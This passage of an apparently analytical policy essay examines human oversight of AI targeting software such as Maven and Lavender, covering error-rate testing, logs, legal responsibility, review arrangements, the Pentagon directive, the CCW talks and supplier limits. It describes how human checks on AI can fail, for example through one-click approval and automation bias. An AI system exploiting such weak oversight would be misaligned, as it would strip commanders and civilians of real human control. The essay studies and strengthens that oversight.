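The 3/n calculation assumes that someone can tell which answers were errors. Even for factual questions, the answer key has to be more accurate than the team. If the experts who wrote it were wrong about 1% of the files, a perfect team would appear to make 30 mistakes in 3,000 trials, while a team that made the same errors as the experts would appear to make none.

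Tests of proportionality may have no answer key, because experts given the same facts often disagree. A tester could score only the cases on which nearly all experts agree. This would catch a team willing to kill a hundred patients to disable one radio, but it would leave out the cases where judgement matters most.

The force can still test much of the work behind a judgement that an attack is lawful. It can check, for example, whether a team planning to attack a power station found out that the station supplies a hospital, and whether the team looked for a way to achieve the same result without harming anyone. Such checks fit Article 57, which requires commanders to take feasible precautions as well as to reach an acceptable result.

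A low error rate can tempt states to treat probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that this may weaken the protection of civilians. The duty to verify applies to each attack, and an error rate only describes a large group of them. A commander who knows that the process is right 999 times in 1,000 still has to check the facts of the attack at hand, such as a bakery's opening hours.

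### Logs and investigations

Investigators can use operational logs to check whether a team works in the field as it did in trials. A useful log of the warehouse strike would record the software version, the date of every image, the options on the screen and what the commander opened before approving. An investigator could then establish that the old date was on the commander's screen, but not whether the commander considered it.

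Several of the Senate bills would require logs or other records, but Just Security notes that they give little guidance on what a force must keep to reconstruct a decision. If a log shows only that one reviewer approved 500 proposals, an investigator can't tell whether all 500 were sound or the reviewer had stopped checking. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, suggests in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that audit trails using blockchain could help investigators. Such a trail can make it hard to alter an entry unnoticed, but it can't show that the entry was true or that staff recorded a decision they made by telephone.

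Investigations after strikes come closest to showing whom the force actually hit. The ICRC recommends that they also examine how reliable the software's output was and how people responded to it. But investigators mostly look at strikes that somebody has complained about. If a force strikes 1,000 targets, receives 20 complaints and upholds two, it has not shown that its error rate is 0.2%, because some survivors never complain and investigators may wrongly reject some complaints.

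Investigating a random sample would give a better estimate. If investigators picked 300 of the 17,000 strikes in Iran at random and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1%, or about 170 strikes. This would work only if they could learn what had been in each building, which is difficult in enemy territory. Outsiders would also have to see the results, but the Pentagon has not released even its report on Minab.

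### Who answers when the team is wrong

The ICRC holds that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. A test certificate can support a commander's decision, but the commander must still meet their own legal duties. A breach of those duties is not always a crime. Whether someone has committed the war crime of attacking civilians depends largely on what they knew and intended.

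| State of mind | Example | Is it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | An officer knows that a building is a school with no military use and attacks it | Yes |
| Recklessness | An officer sees that the record is old, recognises a serious risk that the building is civilian and attacks without checking | Depends on the court |
| Negligence | An officer should have checked the date but never thinks of it | Generally no, though it may breach Article 57 |
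| No fault | An officer makes every feasible check but a hidden error misleads them | No |

The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient in *Galić*, while the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Bo points out that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Writing about Minab in March 2026, Bo argued that the failures were so apparent that the targeteers could hardly deny having intended an unlawful attack or accepted the risk of one.

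That conclusion seems too hasty to apply to everyone involved. Anyone who studied a recent image would have seen the playground, but some planners may never have looked at one, which would be negligence. The reports that commanders bypassed warnings are stronger evidence, but only against those commanders.

Under *command responsibility*, commanders are criminally responsible for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an operator who honestly believed the software's output and was at most careless may not have committed one.

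Critics use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where civilians die without anyone having a guilty mind, because the programmer did not choose the target, the operator trusted the software, and the commander trusted both. Opaque software can widen the gap by making it hard to prove what anyone could have foreseen.

West thinks critics exaggerate the problem. Many people are involved with any weapon, and honest mistakes with ordinary weapons also kill civilians without anyone committing a crime. West accepts that software may fail in ways nobody could have foreseen, in which case no individual is criminally liable. But the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their instructions. If an attack violates the law, the state must stop the violation and make reparations, even if nobody has identified a guilty officer.

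This reply is mostly convincing as a description of the law, but it is less reassuring about enforcement. Barakat would have needed to prove his case to a government that held the records and had already rejected his claim.

West's argument is strongest on the decision to use a system at all. Commanders must reasonably understand how the system works and authorise it only for uses consistent with its purpose and the law. West argues that they may not rely on it if they lack grounds for confidence that it will comply. The same reasoning applies to the team around the software. The officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender may have had no way to discover a mistake, but investigators can question the people who decided how many officers would check the names, what they would check and how accurate the list had to be.

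Proving a crime against a commander would still be difficult, because a commander may know that some names on a list are wrong without knowing which ones, and every intelligence process produces some mistakes. The case for recklessness is stronger if the commander knew that the errors were common and that a feasible check would have removed many of them. Team trials would provide that knowledge, so a cautious commander has a reason to want them, though a cynical one may avoid them for the same reason. On West's account, avoiding trials is no defence, because a commander with no evidence about how the team performs has no grounds for relying on it.

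## Teaming arrangements that could strengthen or weaken that confidence

A force can improve or worsen its targeting teams' performance without modifying the software. It can restrict the software to certain tasks, give reviewers more time or better evidence, or reduce their role to one click. Researchers have tested few of these arrangements on real targeting teams, so the case for most of them rests on accidents, experiments in other fields and some arithmetic.

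### Limits on tasks and settings

A 2024 expert report from the ICRC and the Geneva Academy suggests restricting decision-support systems to certain tasks or contexts. For example, a force might let software search for missile launchers but not score people, or use it at sea but not in towns. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, see potential as well as risks in using such systems when officers make legal determinations.

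Limits make sense because software is often less accurate outside the conditions it was tested in, as Maven was in bad weather. But a limit helps only if whoever takes over does better than the software would have. Suppose software misjudges 1% of buildings on clear days and 10% in fog, and a force assesses 800 buildings in clear weather and 200 in fog. If it uses the software throughout, it will make 28 mistakes. If it bans the software in fog and its analysts misjudge 5% of the foggy cases, the total falls to 18. If the analysts misjudge 15%, the total rises to 38, and the force would do better to wait for the fog to lift.

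Limits also weaken over time, as they did when Maven moved from video analysis into targeting. A force can make a limit harder to ignore by building it into the software, so that the software will not produce a score for a person, instead of only writing it in a manual.

### Pauses for legal judgement

The same expert report suggests slowing the process at points where the law requires a human assessment. In the warehouse case, the force could require a pause before the file reaches the commander, so the legal adviser can find out what the trucks carry, and another just before the pilot releases the bomb, so the pilot can look at the street.

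There seems to be no published trial of how many mistakes such pauses prevent. The number probably depends on whether people can use the time to get new evidence, such as a recent satellite image. Pauses are dangerous when a threat is immediate. A compulsory delay would probably have saved the British Tornado in 2003, but the Patriot crew might have died during the delay if the missile on their screen had been real.

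Pauses can easily fail for lack of staff. Suppose software proposes 40 targets an hour and a legal adviser needs 15 minutes to review each one. The force needs ten advisers to keep up. If it has only four, they review 16 targets an hour, so the backlog grows by 24 an hour and reaches 288 by the end of a 12-hour shift. The commander will then be under heavy pressure to shorten the pause. Human Rights Watch would instead require forces to keep the speed and scale of these systems "within the cognitive capacities of users". With four advisers, the software could then propose no more than 16 targets an hour.

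Armies are mostly moving the other way. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is worth having if they catch mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose software wrongly proposes 100 civilian buildings as targets and the first reviewer catches 50. A second reviewer who has separate sources and catches half of the rest would let 25 through. One who reads the same file as the first and catches only a tenth of the rest would let 45 through, so doubling the reviewing staff would prevent only five more mistakes.

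Separate sources could be another sensor, an informant or an analyst who knows the town. The second reviewer should also record a judgement before seeing the software's score or the first reviewer's answer. The house-price experiment supports giving the reviewer different information from the software's, though pricing a house is very different from judging a target.

Requiring two signatures can also make both reviewers less careful if each relies on the other's check, as military planners relied on the CIA's before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A force could reduce this risk by giving each reviewer a different question, such as what the enemy now uses the building for and who else is inside.

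### The age and source of data

A reviewer can judge the label "headquarters" better if the screen shows that an analyst applied it in April, from a drone image, and that nobody has checked it since. But showing a record's age may not be enough, since commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike.

A force could instead give each record an expiry date that depends on how quickly such places change:

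maximum age in days = ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − q)

Here q is the chance that a building changes use on a given day, and r is the chance of an outdated label that the force will tolerate before it looks again. Suppose r is 5%. A building near the front line, with q at 0.5%, needs a new look after about 10 days. A building in a quiet town, where q might be 0.01%, needs one after about 17 months. Nobody knows these rates precisely. The 5% only sets the date by which an analyst must look again, and is not a threshold for attacking anything.

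When the date passes, the software could take the target off the strike list, so a commander in a hurry would have to put it back deliberately. The date should be extended only when an analyst examines new evidence. Otherwise, repeated renewals like those reported for the Minab site would make an old record look current.

### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Larry Lewis, an American researcher on civilian harm, has argued for using AI to protect civilians as well as to find targets, for example by warning a crew about civilians the crew has missed. Palantir reportedly added a check for flawed intelligence to Maven after the Minab strike, but neither the company nor the Pentagon appears to have published the check's error rates.

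The main danger is what people conclude when the software raises no objection. If 100 of 10,000 proposed targets were civilian, and the software performed about as well as the language models that Li and colleagues tested with lawyers' checklists, it would flag 84 of the 100, along with about 590 lawful targets. About 1 in 580 of the targets it did not flag would be civilian, compared with 1 in 100 of all proposed targets.

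Now suppose that all 100 mistakes came from an old map that the check also uses. The check would flag none of them, and about 1 in 94 of the unflagged targets would be civilian. A reviewer who saw only a green tick could not tell which case applied. A more useful screen would show what the software had compared and what it lacked. It might show that the list of protected sites had no entry for the building but that the newest image was three years old.

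### Records of disagreement

A log can show whether reviewers contribute anything only if it includes the reviewer's first judgement, the software's proposal, the final decision and the reason for any change. If reviewers objected to 40 of 1,000 proposals and investigators later found 30 of those objections justified, the force would know that its reviewers catch real mistakes.

Recording an objection does not make anyone act on it. The Vincennes fired even though one of its officers had suggested aloud that the aircraft might be commercial. When there is more time, a force could send any target with a recorded objection to a second commander. Even that will fail if officers who frequently object get a reputation for being slow, because they will stop logging their doubts.

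### Training and the approval click

The West Point study can't show whether training made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice. Training seems most likely to help if staff practise on the system they will use, watch it fail in realistic ways and learn afterwards which of its answers were wrong. A software update can make what they learned out of date.

Staff also need a procedure to practise. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, offers units five draft procedures because formal doctrine does not yet include them. It also compares the wordings that Australia's allies use for the human role. These differ, so staff in a coalition may have to fight under a different wording from the one they trained under.

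The least reassuring arrangement is one in which a person only accepts or rejects a machine's proposal with a click. This identifies who made the decision and gives that person a last chance to stop the action. But an officer who sees only a map pin and a score will catch very few mistakes.

Requiring an officer's approval can even make a team worse if the officer barely reviews the proposals. Suppose analysts catch 50 of 100 wrong proposals when they know nobody will check their work, but might catch only 40 if they relax because an officer has to approve the result. If the officer then catches six of the remaining 60, 54 get through instead of 50.

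### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose a different relationship between people and autonomous machines. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which they take to mean direct oversight by a person who can intervene in time. They argue that such control gives up much of the machine's speed and may be impossible if an enemy jams the radio link.

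Their alternative, "meaningful human command", builds on mission command, a doctrine that many Western armies profess. The commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Under the proposal, a machine could be one of those subordinates. A commander might order it to destroy the drone launchers along a road by evening, keep away from occupied buildings and return if it loses contact for twenty minutes.

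The point about jamming is a good one, since a weapon that needs constant supervision becomes useless or dangerous when jamming cuts it off. But a human subordinate can interpret an order in ways that a machine may not be able to. Hepworth and colleagues include an assessment that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines and that a commander's intent applies only in part. A pilot who sees the bakery lights can work out why the commander chose one in the morning, while a machine with the same order might know only the hour.

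The pilot also has a legal duty to suspend the attack, which a machine cannot have, so replacing the pilot removes someone who could be held accountable for the result. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. That is true, but people may make those decisions hours before the relevant facts arise.

Their case rests on an illustrative scenario, not an experiment. They also cite a survey in which US cadets were more willing to serve in teams where people direct machines than in teams where machines direct people, but the survey did not test which teams would make fewer mistakes. In 2023 the researcher Kate Devitt proposed an earlier version of the idea that seems easier to test. Devitt's "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients write about their future care, set out beforehand what a machine may do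 in a range of situations. A force can check whether a machine keeps to a written limit much more easily than whether it has understood an intention.

### What states require

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public edition, *DoDD 3000.09* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), still requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase sets no minimum for time, information or number of reviewers.

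The directive also leaves out most decision support, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers a missile that chooses its own target, but not software that recommends a building as a target to the officer who launches the missile. Maven falls outside the directive unless the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That change could bring software like Maven under the directive.

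The directive's wording may change soon. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition. The memorandum aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Gallego. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement.

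The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would put the phrase into law by requiring staff to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without such judgement, which would extend the requirement to decision support. The bill does not describe what that judgement should involve, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

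A separate bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would apply a human-judgment rule to AI capabilities in general, with exemptions. It would also require that operators be able to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate a system, since they would not know when to deactivate it if they could not detect such behaviour.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its non-binding measures cover military AI broadly and include training users to guard against automation bias. Human Rights Watch finds such commitments too abstract and warns that the language of "responsibility" may obscure states' existing duties under international law.

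In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note. Judgement and control are different. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding to launch a weapon that nobody can then recall, whereas control usually implies some ability to intervene afterwards. "Context-appropriate" does not specify how much of each a given attack needs.

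| Rule or proposal | Does it cover decision support? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | Binds the US military, but the Pentagon can rewrite it |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill | Yes, when AI plans attacks | None unless it becomes law |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Not binding |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not if a person makes the decision to attack | Undecided |

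### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 states backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). JURIST cites a count of 98 from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which includes states that were only open to negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law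 already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes from a pro-treaty standpoint how the text weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, "protocol" had become "instrument", which left its legal force open. Russia still objected, and by 3:30 a.m. delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

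Government experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Løvold thinks states wanting a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. That would free them from the veto, but the big arms producers could stay out.

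Even a strong treaty might not affect Maven or Lavender, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, not decision support. If the final rules keep that limit, a state could exempt a weapon by having a person click to approve its attacks. The drafters could prevent this by specifying what that person must know and have time to check.

Human Rights Watch wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. For other military AI, it wants an immediate moratorium on using any system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have safeguards in place, including meaningful human control and outputs that people can explain and trace. The moratorium would rule out lists like Lavender's, though its wording may allow software that only raises objections. It would not correct an old database like the one behind the Minab strike.

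### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models, as Anthropic tried to do in its 2026 contract dispute with the Pentagon. Maven has since moved to other companies' models, and the Pentagon was due to move the rest of its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent reported. The June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026).

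The government has a reasonable case for that ban, since a company that switched off a model mid-operation could endanger troops and civilians. But a supplier may know better than any officer where its model fails, and a contract is one of the few places where it can insist on a limit. Even then, the supplier may be unable to tell whether a force respects the limit in classified work, and the force can switch to another supplier, as it did with Maven. Anthropic's terms were also narrow. They ruled out weapons that act alone but still let Maven's users have Claude rank targets for a person to approve.
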